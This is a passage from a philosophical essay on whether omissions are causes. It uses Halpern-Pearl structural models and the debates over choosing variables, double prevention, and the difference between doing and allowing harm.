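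The same choice arises in a more serious case, which the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza devised, Sartorio later used, and Bernstein describes. A man sees a child drowning and deliberately doesn't jump in. He doesn't know that the water is full of sharks, which would have stopped him from reaching the child. Like the crack, the sharks are there whether or not he jumps, but they attack only if he does, so a model with a variable for the attack has the same equations as the leaking pipe. Under the 2015 definition, his omission is a cause of the death if we hold the attack at "doesn't occur". Sartorio thinks that he isn't responsible for the death, and that an omission can't cause an outcome that would have occurred anyway. To agree with her about the sharks, a modeller has to rule out a setting in which the man swims through shark-filled water and no shark attacks. But some swimmers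 do get past sharks, so this setting is harder to rule out than a cracked pipe that doesn't leak.

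## Choosing which possible actions to model

Adding a variable for the leaking water made Barry's failure to switch on the sprinkler a cause by itself, where before it was only part of one. In Putin's case, the modeller's choice determines whether his omission counts as a cause at all. An obvious objection is that the modeller is choosing what killed the plant rather than finding out.

A modeller could use the same freedom to blame almost anyone. Consider three models, each with a variable for only one person who might have watered the plant (B for Billy, S for Suzy's sister Maggie, P for Putin):

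D = 1 − B

D = 1 − S

D = 1 − P

Each equation is correct as long as the other two people stay away, which they did. But in the first model only Billy's omission causes the death, in the second only Maggie's, and in the third only Putin's. Someone who wanted to protect Billy from blame could therefore use the second or third model without writing a false equation.

Halpern and Pearl reply that modellers must defend their models. They defend leaving Putin out of theirs by calling the idea of his watering the plant ridiculous. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) compare this to a court case. A lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident must be able to justify the model behind the argument, and the other side needs to know what counts as a legitimate attack on it. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective.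 If asked for the cause of a serious traffic accident, an engineer might name the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Halpern and Hitchcock think all these answers are reasonable and each reflects a different choice of variables.

This is a fair reply to anyone who says that anything goes. A lawyer who offered the court D = 1 − P would have to explain why Putin might have watered the plant but Billy couldn't have. The reply works less well against someone who simply asks whether Putin's omission caused the plant's death. That question raises the possibility of Putin watering the plant, so the modeller can no longer leave P out on the grounds that nobody would think of it. Disallowing Putin's watering gives the answer "no", but only because the modeller finds the possibility ridiculous.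 It isn't clear why that should matter when everyone agrees that the watering would have saved the plant.

Ridiculousness also doesn't match what people judge. If "ridiculous" means improbable, McGrath's habitual liar is a counterexample, since he was never going to water the plant but his omission is still a cause. Beebee's Brown is another, since he could easily have crossed the city to water the office plants but people don't judge his omission a cause. "Ridiculous" seems to mean something closer to "none of his business", in which case the modeller is relying on the same norms as McGrath.

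### Rules for choosing variables

In his 2001 paper on structural equations, Hitchcock suggests that the values of a variable should represent only possibilities that we are willing to take seriously. This gives Halpern and Pearl's verdicts about all three people. Suzy takes seriously the possibility of Billy watering the plant, and of Maggie watering it, since Maggie was in the house, but not of Putin watering it. But the rule depends on people's attitudes, so Suzy and a philosopher who does take seriously the possibility of Putin watering the plant will get different models, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either model.

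Halpern and Hitchcock seek a firmer basis for criticising a set of variables. They propose showing that it leads to equations that are inaccurate, misleading or incomplete about the effects of interventions. Several of their examples are relevant to omissions.

The values a variable needs depend on which effects we want to model. Suppose a homeowner returns from a trip to find the front door stuck. A normal push won't open it, but a solid push with the shoulder will. A two-valued variable for whether the homeowner gives a solid push is enough to model whether the door opens. But if the homeowner has also forgotten to disarm an alarm that goes off at any push, the variable needs a third value for the normal push. Similarly, a variable for whether Billy waters the plant properly is enough to model the plant's death, but not a stain on the windowsill that even a splash would have caused.

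Another rule blocks Lewis's claim that his birth was a cause of his death. Suppose Jones dies suddenly, just before turning 80, and the modeller uses a variable for whether he dies then or goes on living. Both values presuppose that he was born, so the variable would have no value if he hadn't been. A model that contains it therefore can't make his birth a cause of his death. The rule doesn't help to exclude Putin, because the variable for whether the plant lives or dies has a value whatever he does.

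Halpern and Hitchcock also require that the values of different variables not be logically related. Martha can't say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", so it makes no sense to intervene on the two separately. For the same reason, a model with separate variables for whether Billy, Maggie and Putin water the plant shouldn't have another for whether any of them does. A modeller can treat the cause as the individual omissions or, as Dowe prefers, as the plant's getting no water from anyone, but can't put both in one model.

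In their last example, a careless camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his campfire will start a forest fire. If F = 1 means that there is a fire at some time and C = 1 that he goes camping, the equations are C = 1 − F and F = C, which have no solution. Separate variables for a fire in May and a fire in June solve the problem. A modeller can easily make the same mistake with an omission that lasts a week. Suppose Maggie waters the plant if she finds the soil dry. With a single variable Q for dry soil, the equations would be S = Q and Q = 1 − S, which again have no solution. The modeller needs one variable for the soil before her visit and another for the soil afterwards.

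These rules exclude many bad models, but the model with Billy, Maggie and Putin satisfies all of them. Putin either waters the plant or he doesn't, this is logically independent of what the others do, and the equation correctly predicts what would happen in each case. The model's only fault is that it counts Putin's omission as a cause.

### Enough variables

In 2017, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer published another set of conditions for when a model is apt, meaning that it represents a case well enough for us to trust the causal conclusions we draw from it. The values of each variable must exclude one another and cover all the alternatives, different variables must stand for distinct things, and the model must be accurate. It must also include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the case. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* discusses these conditions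 in detail.

The last condition is meant for cases like this one. An assassin plans to poison a king's coffee but changes her mind. The king's bodyguard has already put an antidote in the coffee, as he does every morning, and the king survives. Intuitively, the antidote didn't cause his survival, because there was no poison. But a model with variables only for the poison, the antidote and the survival has the same equations as a model of two children whose rocks hit a window at the same moment, where it is natural to count both throws as causes. Blanchard and Schaffer respond that the model of the coffee is missing a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison, which it didn't. With that variable added, giving the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

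McDonald thinks this is the right kind of solution but objects that "essential" is too vague, and proposes a test for whether to add a variable between two others, where the first influences the second. If the first then influences the second only through the new variable, the new variable fully mediates between them, and we can safely leave it out. For example, Suzy's rock hitting the window fully mediates between her throw and the shattering. If the first variable also keeps an influence of its own, the new variable only partially mediates, and an apt model must include it. Neutralising the poison partially mediates, since the king's survival depends both on whether there is poison in the coffee and on whether something neutralises it.

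McDonald's test requires the model of the sprinkler with the cracked pipe to include the leak. Switching on the sprinkler sends water towards the plant but also makes the water leak away, so the leak partially mediates between the switch and the plant. With the leak included, Barry's failure to switch on the sprinkler is a cause by itself. This answer is definite but strange, because the plant would have stayed dry even if he had switched it on. The test also requires a variable for the shark attack in the case of the drowning child, which conflicts with Sartorio's view of that case.

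The test gives no guidance about Putin. What he does doesn't depend on what Billy does, so P doesn't mediate between Billy and the plant, and a model can be apt by this test with or without P. The same is true of Maggie. McDonald says in a note that the test isn't meant to help with omissions, and that Blanchard and Schaffer use a different condition for those. Hitchcock's rule about serious possibilities is a natural candidate, but different people take different possibilities seriously.

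### Accurate relative to what?

McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that even a model's accuracy depends on which possibilities we have in mind. Suppose a switch controls two lamps, with the first on when the switch is up and the second on when it is down. There is only one piece of copper wire to complete either circuit, so the lamps can't both be on. If we hold the wiring fixed, "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" exclude each other and should be values of one variable. If we allow that somebody might have added a second piece of wire, both lamps could be on at once, so the two states need separate variables.

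The truth of the counterfactuals can vary in the same way. A pigeon named Alice pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. The claim that she would have pecked at any red chip is true if we hold the factory's output fixed, since every red chip there is scarlet, but false if we allow that the chip could have been crimson.

McDonald applies this to the Prince of Wales, who ate biscuits when he should have been watering the Queen's plant. Suppose the greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:20, biscuits are available only then, and the fastest runner needs 20 minutes to get from one to the other. Given these facts, the Prince must either eat biscuits or water the plant. A model with one variable for both actions is then accurate, and eating the biscuits caused the plant's death. If he could have eaten biscuits while watering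 the plant, that model isn't accurate and the eating wasn't a cause. McDonald concludes that actual causation is itself relative to a range of background possibilities, so the claim that the biscuits killed the plant is incomplete until we specify that range.

McDonald doesn't discuss Putin, but the view applies to him easily. Putin's failure to water the plant wasn't a cause if we hold fixed that he spent the week in Moscow, since he then couldn't have watered it, but it was a cause if we allow that he might have travelled. Suzy and the philosopher can therefore both be right. Asking about Putin brings in more possibilities, which changes the question but not what happened to the plant last week.

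Billy's case is harder if he also spent the week in another city. If we hold everyone's whereabouts fixed, his omission isn't a cause either, and the only remaining cause is the omission by Maggie, who was in the house. To get the usual verdict, we have to hold Putin's whereabouts fixed while letting Billy's vary, and McDonald's view doesn't tell us to do that. McDonald expects people to prefer causal claims that hold up in everyday circumstances, because people can use such claims without keeping track of peculiar facts. That might explain the difference, since friends who have promised to water a plant often do so and presidents hardly ever water strangers' plants. But it explains why we are interested in one set of possibilities, not why the others give the wrong answer. McDonald accepts that there is no single correct set of possibilities, but holds that what caused what is not up to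 us once we have fixed the set.

### Larry the loan shark

Adding Putin to the model introduces a new candidate cause but doesn't change the verdict about Billy. Other additions can change the verdict about an existing candidate. In Halpern and Pearl's example, a factory machine accidentally severs Fred's finger. Let FS = 1 if the machine severs the finger and FF = 1 if the finger works a month later. The finger works whether or not the accident happens, so the accident isn't a cause of its working.

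To add Larry the loan shark, let LL = 1 if he is waiting outside the factory and LC = 1 if he cuts off the finger and throws it away. Since the accident would make him miss his chance,

LC = LL × (1 − FS) and FF = 1 − LC.

The actual values are FS = 1, LL = 0, LC = 0 and FF = 1. Under the 2005 definition, the contingency LL = 1 now makes the accident a cause of Fred's having a working finger, even though what happened to him is the same.

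Once the modeller includes a variable for Larry, his absence, which is an omission, also becomes a cause, because if there had been no accident, Fred's finger would work only if Larry stayed away. The 2015 definition is a little stricter. Under it, neither the accident nor Larry's absence is a cause by itself, because changing either one while the other keeps its actual value leaves Fred with a working finger. If both change, he loses the finger, so together they are a cause and each is part of it.

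A modeller can undo these changes by disallowing Larry's waiting, but a critic might wonder whether the verdict would ever stop changing as more variables were added. Halpern and Hitchcock think this matters in practice. A lawyer could reasonably object to a model that stopped at the seventh variable if each new one reversed the verdict. If the verdict eventually stopped changing, that would be a strong reason to accept the model reached at that point. They suspect that new variables affect existing verdicts only if they create new paths of influence, as the variables for Larry do between the accident and the finger.

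### Do the verdicts settle down?

*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) studies what happens when a modeller adds variables "conservatively", which means without changing the relations among the variables already in the model. Adding Larry is conservative if he isn't waiting in any context the model covers. Halpern proves that, under the 2005 definition, the answer to whether one event is a cause of another can switch between yes and no forever as the modeller adds variables.

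His construction starts with two unrelated variables, which I will call C and E, both with the value 1. Since E doesn't depend on C, C = 1 is not a cause of E = 1. The modeller then adds variables in pairs.

1. Add X, whose actual value is 1, and let E be 0 only if C and X are both 0. Now C = 1 is a cause of E = 1, under the contingency X = 0. This is Fred's case, with C as the accident, E as the working finger and X = 0 as Larry's waiting.
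2. Add Y, which copies X. Let E be 0 if C, X and Y are all 0, or if C is 1 and X and Y differ. To make E depend on C, we need X and Y both to be 0. But clause (b) of the definition also requires E to stay at 1 when C is 1 and only one of them is 0, and it doesn't. So C = 1 is no longer a cause.

Adding another pair of variables makes C = 1 a cause again and then not a cause, and this can be repeated without end. The construction doesn't work for the 2015 definition, which requires X to keep its actual value of 1.

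Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doesn't think it is a problem in practice, because the new variables matter only when they take abnormal values. He ranks combinations of values by normality and accepts a witness only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. He then assumes that any combination in which a new variable departs from its equation, given the actual context, fails this standard. Under that assumption, if a single variable's value isn't a cause, no number of conservative additions can make it one. Larry's waiting is less normal than his absence, so Fred's accident never becomes a cause.

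Causes with several parts are slightly less stable. In Halpern's example, two optical scanners record a vote and another device combines their outputs. The candidate wins if the vote is for them, or if the first scanner or the combining device registers a vote for them. The first scanner's reading is a cause of the victory by itself, so the minimality condition AC3 rules out the two readings together as a cause. Adding one variable to the model makes the pair a cause instead of the first reading alone. Adding another stops the pair from being a cause too. But Halpern proves that, under his assumption, something that stops being a cause can't become one again.

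The assumption also affects which omissions count as causes, though Halpern doesn't draw this consequence. Suppose the modeller starts with Billy and adds Putin later. Any combination in which Putin waters the plant is then less normal than what happened, so his omission isn't a cause. This is the usual verdict, but it depends on the order in which people enter the model. Maggie's omission isn't a cause either if she is added later, and Billy's omission isn't a cause if the modeller starts with Putin and then adds Billy.

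Halpern admits the assumption is strong, but defends it by saying that the variables we leave out typically have the values we expect, which is why we don't notice them. That would explain why nobody leaves Billy out, since we expected him to keep his promise. So the theorem gives the right results about omissions if the modeller has already included the right people, but it doesn't help the modeller decide who they are.

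### From a model to the world

Halpern, Pearl and Hitchcock say that causation is always relative to a model, though Suzy doesn't mention one when she says that Billy's failure to water the plant caused its death. On their view, her claim is true in some models. If she denies that Putin's failure to water it was also a cause, and a philosopher says that it was, they may just be using different models. They can still argue about which model is better, but they don't contradict each other unless they are using the same one. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks, as McGrath does, that Suzy's denial is right.

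Most philosophers who want a claim about the world say instead, as McDonald notes, that one thing caused another if some apt model makes it a cause. Leaving Putin out of a model then doesn't show that his omission wasn't a cause, because one apt model that includes him is enough to show that it was. The model with Billy, Maggie and Putin is accurate and meets every condition except, perhaps, the one about serious possibilities. If we drop that condition, Putin's omission caused the plant's death, and so did everybody else's. This is Lewis's view again, and it needs an explanation of why people deny that these omissions are causes.

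Ned Hall requires every apt model, not just one, to count an omission as a cause, but this doesn't resolve McGrath's dilemma that either no omissions are causes or too many are. If D = 1 − S is apt, then an apt model can lack a variable for someone, in this case Billy. If lacking a variable for a person counts against their omission being a cause, then no omission is a cause, because for each person there is an accurate model that leaves them out. If we consult only the models that include the person, Putin's omission is a cause again.

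J. Dmitri Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021) tries to make the theory of causation itself independent of the choice of model. The theory's verdicts stay the same when a modeller removes an inessential variable. According to McDonald, a variable that the model's equations determine is inessential mainly if it fully mediates between others. The theory therefore gives the same verdict whether or not the model includes the water's movement from the soil to the roots.

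This is a gain, but it doesn't settle whose actions belong in the model. P isn't on a route from Billy to the plant, so it isn't inessential in this sense. Even if removing P leaves the verdict about Billy unchanged, the smaller model contains no verdict about Putin to compare with the larger one's. Gallow also distinguishes between normal and deviant behaviour, and holds that causes pass deviance on to their effects. That distinction might separate Billy, who broke a promise, from Putin, who did what he always does. But then the distinction, rather than the invariance, would exclude Putin.

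### Causation in a simplified model

Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, criticizes most work on actual causation for relying on conflicting intuitions about examples. He starts from the purpose of actual causation claims, which he says is to help people learn and communicate how things influence one another. He defines actual causation as counterfactual dependence in some simplified version of the model.

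In the models Beckers uses, an equation can leave the outcome open. To simplify a model, we remove one or more arrows of influence, so that some variables no longer influence others even indirectly. The equation for an affected variable then allows every value that the missing influence could have produced. In the two-rock case, we can remove the arrow from "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to "the bottle shatters". The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, but if hers doesn't, it may or may not shatter. So if Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle might have stayed whole, which Beckers considers enough to make her throw a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because it has no influence on the bottle in any simplification of the model.

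Simplifying a model removes arrows but never adds variables. An omission with no variable in the original model therefore has none in any simplified version, so it can't be a cause under Beckers's definition. If the original model has a variable for Putin's omission, the omission is a cause, because the plant's death depends on it in that model. It would still be a cause if we removed the arrow from Putin to the plant, since the definition requires dependence in at least one version of the model.

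Beckers discusses a case in which adding a variable can turn an omission into a cause. Suzy doesn't throw her rock, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her failure to throw didn't cause the shattering, but under a definition that Beckers proposed earlier, it counted as a cause if the modeller added an endogenous variable for whether her aim was accurate. His new definition avoids this result. He would also prefer to leave the variable out and use an equation that allows her rock to either hit or miss the bottle if she throws it.

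The same device helps when acting might not have worked, as with the man who doesn't jump into shark-filled water to save a child. If he might have got past the sharks, we can write an equation on which the child drowns if the man doesn't jump and may or may not drown if he does. His failure to jump is then a cause under Beckers's definition. If the sharks would certainly have stopped him, the child drowns either way and the man's omission isn't a cause, which is what Sartorio thinks. But this result, too, depends on the choice of variables. If we add a variable for the shark attack, we can remove the arrow from the attack to the drowning. The child might then have lived if the man had jumped, and the man's omission is a cause.

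## Whether omissions and actions are causes in the same sense

Every model so far has treated acting and failing to act as two values of one variable, and the HP definition tests both values in the same way. Many philosophers and lawyers think that a friend who doesn't water a plant doesn't cause its death in the way that Bertha would if she poured acid on it, and perhaps doesn't cause it at all. The equations of a structural model can't express this view, because nothing in them marks which value is the action.

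The story of Billy's two doctors, in which a second dose would kill him, shows this. Let M = 1 if Monday's doctor gives him a dose, T = 1 if Tuesday's doctor does, and K = 1 if he is dead on Wednesday. The equations are

T = 1 − M

K = M × T.

In the story, M = 1, T = 0 and K = 0. Tuesday's omission (T = 0) is a cause of Billy's being alive.

In Halpern and Pearl's other reading of these equations, stopping the medicine is fatal, and T = 0 means that Tuesday's doctor gives the dose. T = 0 is still a cause of Billy's being alive, but it is now an action.

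You can swap the values of any two-valued variable X by defining X* = 1 − X and rewriting the equations in terms of X*. Setting X* to 0 then has the same effect on every other variable as setting X to 1 did. The HP definition depends only on what happens when a variable moves from its actual value to another one, so every test gives the same result. In the plant model, we could replace W with N, where N = 1 if the friend neglects the plant. The equation D = 1 − W then becomes D = N, which makes the omission look like an action.

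Some might call this a defect in the models, though it isn't always clear which value should carry the mark. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath. This takes effort, which suggests an action, but it saves her because she doesn't breathe in, which suggests an omission. If actions and omissions are causes in different senses, we have to settle which this is before we can say in what sense she saved herself. Still, one hard case doesn't show that there is no distinction. The friend who spent the week in another city clearly omitted to water the plant.

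Halpern and Hitchcock also observe that people who disagree about omissions usually agree about the causal structure. Everyone accepts that the homeowner's flowers would have lived if the weather had been cooler or the neighbour had watered them. But some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others also count the neighbour's omission or give it a lesser status. Any argument for treating omissions differently must therefore rest on something other than the structural equations.

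### Are causes always events?

The simplest argument that omissions cause nothing is that causation is a relation between events, and an omission isn't an event. Beebee accepts this conclusion and says that omissions only help to explain outcomes. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's blunter view that omissions are "literally nothing at all" and that absent elephants don't make grass grow. Moore also thinks that "nothing comes from nothing" is good metaphysics.

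The premise most open to question is that causes and effects must be events. The philosopher Hugh Mellor holds that the basic causal claims have the form "E because C", where C and E are facts. For Mellor, "Kim has no children because she used contraception" is a causal truth, although there is no event of her having no children. Lewis came to a similar view, on which causation is a matter of dependence between propositions. His main example was a void, which would kill anyone thrown into it. He thought that denying this was so absurd that any theory requiring the denial must be false.

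Beebee replies that plenty of events cause a death in the void. If a neighbour threw Flora into it, her blood would boil and the air would leave her lungs. On Beebee's view, the void explains only why nothing stopped these events. She accepts that, strictly speaking, the void isn't deadly. That sounds odd, but these events would still cause Flora's death.

Structural models treat omissions and actions as causes in the same sense, as Mellor and Lewis do, but this follows from how Halpern and Pearl use the word "event", not from an argument. They use it to mean a proposition, and "W = 0" is as much a proposition as "W = 1". So a model in which W = 0 is a cause can't refute Beebee, who can accept every counterfactual in it and say that the HP definition uses the word "cause" for some facts that merely explain.

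Meadows (2024), in *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated*, objects to this sort of theory on the grounds that a theory of causation should fit what we already know about causes, and the sciences constantly cite absences as causes. In Fallot's tetralogy, a heart defect, a lack of tissue in the wall between two chambers of the heart causes a shortage of oxygen in the body. It is hard to find a positive event that "a lack of tissue" could refer to, since different blood fills the gap from one moment to the next, and during surgery the gap may contain only air. If absences can't be causes, this well-established medical claim is false, and Meadows thinks we need a better reason to reject it than a theory that rules absences out from the start.

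Other reasons for rejecting negative entities don't seem much better to Meadows. A world without them would be simpler, but simplicity should decide only between theories that fit the evidence equally well. Another possible reason is physicalism, the view that everything in space and time is physical. The usual argument for it is that physical effects have complete causes in purely physical histories, but we would first need to know whether such a history can include absences. The philosopher Stephen Mumford asks how absent water could act on a plant. According to Meadows, Mumford is assuming that causes must act on their effects, which people who believe in causation by absence deny.

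I think Meadows is right about where the burden of proof lies, but Beebee has a better answer than this suggests. A cardiologist could say that the patient is short of oxygen *because* tissue is missing, and would give the same treatment. Doctors only need to know that the patient would be better off with the gap closed, and Beebee can accept that. The medical examples therefore don't show that her view is false, but she still needs an independent argument for the premise about events, and she admits that ordinary judgments don't supply one.

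Meadows grants that it would be a real problem if every bystander's omission counted as a cause, but replies that philosophers haven't tried enough solutions to conclude that none will work. He doubts that norms are the solution and offers the heart defect as a counterexample, since it isn't normal for a child to have a hole there. This example seems to me to support McGrath's account, which would count the missing tissue as a cause because a heart is supposed to have a complete wall.

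### Are causes always physically connected to their effects?

Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* starts with a rock that he didn't throw through a window. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object with a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A causal interaction occurs when two such paths meet and the objects exchange some of that quantity. A thrown rock carries momentum from the thrower to the window and transfers some of it to the glass. If nobody throws a rock, no such process leads to the window. So if causes must be physically connected to their effects in this way, omissions can't be causes.

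Dowe doesn't leave omissions with no status at all. He calls their relation to outcomes quasi-causation and defines it in terms of the real thing. Suppose A didn't occur and B did. The omission of A quasi-caused B if something else, x, occurred such that:

- x caused B; and
- if A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with x.

For the plant, B is its death, A is the friend's watering it, and x is the process of drying out. The drying caused the death, and watering would have interrupted the drying. The friend's omission therefore quasi-caused the death, and so did Putin's, because his watering the plant would also have interrupted the drying. In one of Dowe's examples, you quasi-cause the death of some penguins by failing to hire a plane, fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark from attacking them. Dowe thinks people's knowledge, intentions and duties can explain why some of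 these cases seem much stranger to us than others.

The best reply to this theory is the example of a gun being fired. It is the most famous example in *Causation by Disconnection* (Schaffer 2000), which argues that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2022) describes the mechanism. When the gun is cocked, a catch called the sear keeps a spring from uncoiling. Pulling the trigger moves the sear out of the way. The spring then drives a striker into the cartridge, the powder explodes, and the bullet leaves the barrel.

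A gun's trigger works by what philosophers call double prevention. It stops the sear from preventing the spring from uncoiling, but it doesn't push the spring itself. Pulling the trigger still seems as clear a case as any of causing the gun to fire.

Double prevention is also common in the body. A muscle fibre contracts when calcium prevents a protein called tropomyosin from preventing the contraction. Dowe's model case of genuine causation is a person throwing a rock through a window, but even there the thrower's arm moves by double prevention. A bullet through the heart kills in a similar way, by stopping the heart from supplying the brain with oxygen.

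Dowe is willing to accept consequences of this kind. If you hold someone's head under water until they drown, he says, you only quasi-cause the death, because you do it by keeping oxygen from them. He thinks we rarely notice the difference because we often can't tell which relation we are dealing with and seldom need to. Quasi-causes can serve as means to our ends, as evidence and as explanations, much as causes can. According to Dowe, when we feel certain that a killer caused a death, we are certain that the killer either caused or quasi-caused it.

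This position is consistent, but it no longer separates omissions from actions. Drowning someone is clearly an action, yet on Dowe's theory it is related to the person's death in the same way that failing to water a plant is related to the plant's death. The theory distinguishes between kinds of mechanism, which can require knowledge of physiology to tell apart, and it gives us no reason to think that omissions are causes in a weaker sense than most killings are.

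### Dependence and production

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, thinks that there are two causal relations between events. One is counterfactual dependence. The other is production, which holds when one event helps to generate or bring about another. Hall's argument for the distinction starts from five claims:

- **Transitivity:** if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E.
- **Locality:** a continuous series of intermediate causes, with no gaps in space or time, connects a cause to its effect.
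- **Intrinsicness:** the causal structure of a process depends only on what the process itself is like and on the laws of nature.
- **Dependence:** if one event counterfactually depends on another, separate event, the second is a cause of the first.
- **Omissions:** omissions can be causes and effects.

Each claim is attractive, but the first three conflict with the last two. Hall keeps all five by saying that the first three are true of production and the last two of dependence. On this view, an omission can be a cause only in the sense that something depends on it.

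Hall shows the conflict with cases of double prevention, such as this one set in the Third World War. Suzy is flying a bomber to her target with Billy as her escort. An enemy pilot approaches, Billy shoots him down, and Suzy bombs the target without ever being in trouble. If Billy hadn't fired, the enemy pilot would have shot her down.

Halpern and Pearl's model of the story comes to this. Let B = 1 if Billy shoots down Enemy, G = 1 if Enemy gets past Billy, E = 1 if Enemy shoots down Suzy, S = 1 if Suzy intends to bomb the target, and TD = 1 if she destroys it. The equations are

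G = 1 − B

E = G

TD = S × (1 − E).

Exogenous variables set B and S to 1, so G = 0, E = 0 and TD = 1. If we set B to 0, then G = 1, E = 1 and TD = 0, so Billy's shot is a but-for cause of the target's destruction. Suzy's intention is also a but-for cause, as it should be. Halpern and Pearl include her intention because the model otherwise seems to omit her role in the mission.

Hall makes the case harder by adding a second escort, Hillary, who would have shot down Enemy if Billy hadn't. Let H = 1 if she fires, so that H = G and E = G × (1 − H). Setting B to 0 now makes both G and H equal to 1, so Enemy still fails and the target is still destroyed. But if we hold H at its actual value of 0, the target survives when B is 0, so Billy's shot is a cause under both the 2005 and the 2015 definitions. The same strategy made Barry's omission a cause when Bertha was waiting with the acid. Andreas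 and Guenther (2022) argue that this strategy, which counterfactual theories use to handle backup causes, gives the wrong result in one case of double prevention.

The model's verdict poses a problem for two of Hall's first three claims, locality and intrinsicness. Billy may have been miles from Suzy when he fired, and nothing travelled from his plane to hers or to the target, which is a problem for locality. The problem for intrinsicness is that if Enemy would have turned back anyway, Suzy's mission wouldn't have depended on Billy's shot, though the shot and her flight could have been exactly the same. The friend's omission has both features. Nothing travels from the friend to the plant, and the plant dries out just as it would if there had never been a friend.

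Skow uses an example to show the problem with transitivity. Suzy drops a branch towards a bottle. Billy runs to catch the branch, trips, and gets there too late. His running caused him to trip, and the bottle would have survived if he hadn't tripped. But his running to save the bottle surely didn't cause it to break.

The example of the two doctors gives the same result. Monday's treatment causes Tuesday's omission, and Tuesday's omission causes Billy to be alive, but Monday's treatment doesn't cause him to be alive. Hall sees a tension between transitivity and letting omissions be causes. Halpern and Pearl answer that transitivity also fails in the story where T = 0 means that Tuesday's doctor gives the dose, so omissions can't be the problem. This is a good point about the doctors, but Hall can reply that swapping the values of T still leaves an omission at the end of the chain. In both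 stories, the final outcome is that Billy doesn't die, which is the non-occurrence of an event, and Hall thinks that omissions are unsuitable as effects of production as well as causes.

Halpern and Pearl also say that they don't need two notions of causation, because their 2005 definition has elements of both. Its clause (a) tests for dependence, and clause (b) requires the cause to be enough for the outcome under the contingency, which is something like production, though not much like Hall's. The friend's omission passes clause (b), since the plant still dies when W stays at 0, but Hall would never say that the omission produced the death. The 2015 definition has no clause (b). Hall could reasonably accept the HP definition as an improved account of dependence and say that production is something else.

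If so, the dispute about whether omissions are really causes is partly about which relation we mean. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, goes further than Hall and argues that philosophers should stop looking for a single causal relation and study the many ways events can be connected. Omissions and actions are both connected to their effects in one of these ways, the one that structural models capture.

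### Why the gun and the escort seem different

The gun is also a problem for the idea that double prevention involves only dependence. Most people would say that pulling the trigger made the gun fire, but would hesitate to say that Billy's shot made the target explode. They hesitate even more over another of Hall's stories, in which the enemy pilot's plane blows up because of a malfunction before anyone has ordered him to attack. Skow thinks that these reactions are correct and that there are two kinds of double prevention.

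The sear has been holding back the spring since the gun was cocked, and pulling the trigger ends this, so Skow calls the case *interrupting* double prevention. The enemy pilot would have held Suzy back later, but Billy stopped him before he could start, so Skow calls this case *blocking* double prevention. Skow holds that interrupting is causation and blocking isn't.

Skow's view also handles several other examples well. If two pillars are leaning against each other and you push one away, you cause the other to fall. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, heavy rain in April prevents lightning from starting a forest fire in May, and lightning sets the forest alight in June. The June fire depends on the rain, since otherwise there would have been no forest left to burn, but it would be strange to say that rain caused a fire. On Skow's view it didn't, because the May lightning hadn't yet prevented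 anything when the rain fell. Halpern and Pearl avoid the strange result differently. Their model uses one value for a fire in May and another for a fire in June, which makes the rain a cause of there being a fire in June, but not of there being a fire.

Skow also uses the distinction to answer Hall. Billy can stop Enemy far away from Suzy, but whatever stops the sear has to act where the sear is, right next to the spring, so the gun doesn't threaten locality. Cases like Billy's trip don't threaten it either if we count only interrupting double prevention as causation. Suppose Billy catches the branch for a moment, but a ball he kicked earlier bounces back and hits him, and he drops the branch. Then his running is a cause of the branch's falling.

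A structural model can record the difference between the two kinds if it has one variable for whether the preventer is at work before the crucial act and another for whether it is at work afterwards. The first would be 1 for the sear and 0 for Enemy. But the HP definition doesn't depend on this difference. Both acts are causes under it because the outcome depends on the act in both cases. Someone who agrees with Skow has to add a condition to the definition.

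Under Skow's distinction, if an automatic sprinkler is keeping the plant alive and you switch it off, you cause the plant to die, because you interrupt something that was preventing its death. Never watering the plant doesn't stop anything from preventing its death. Skow also argues that the gun's firing doesn't involve an omission, because the sear stops pushing on the spring. To stop pushing is to change, whereas something can fail to push without ever having pushed.

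This view may give an awkward result in the case of Flora, who watered her neighbour's orchids for thirty days and then stopped. If stopping is a change, perhaps hers was an event and could cause the orchids to die. Barry never started watering Alice's plant, so his failure would be a mere omission. Yet the plants died from lack of water in both cases, and only Barry had promised to water. Skow doesn't discuss these cases and might say that dropping a habit is unlike ceasing to push, but I doubt anyone judging Flora and Barry would care about the difference between stopping and never starting.

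### What depends on it

Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, at least when other things are equal. Holding someone under water seems worse than standing by while they drown. If that is because only the person who holds them under causes the death, it matters a great deal whether omissions are causes.

Skow thinks that the difference between interrupting and blocking tracks this moral difference. It is worse to push away a pillar that is holding up another, so that the second falls on someone's leg, than to stop a distant boulder from rolling to where it would have shielded them. Switching off a dying patient's life support is a harder case for his view. It interrupts what keeps the patient alive, so he has to say that it causes the death, but many people think it easier to justify than a lethal injection. Skow suggests that other things aren't equal here, because switching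 off life support may only return the patient to the condition they would have been in without it, and it may have been permissible never to start it.

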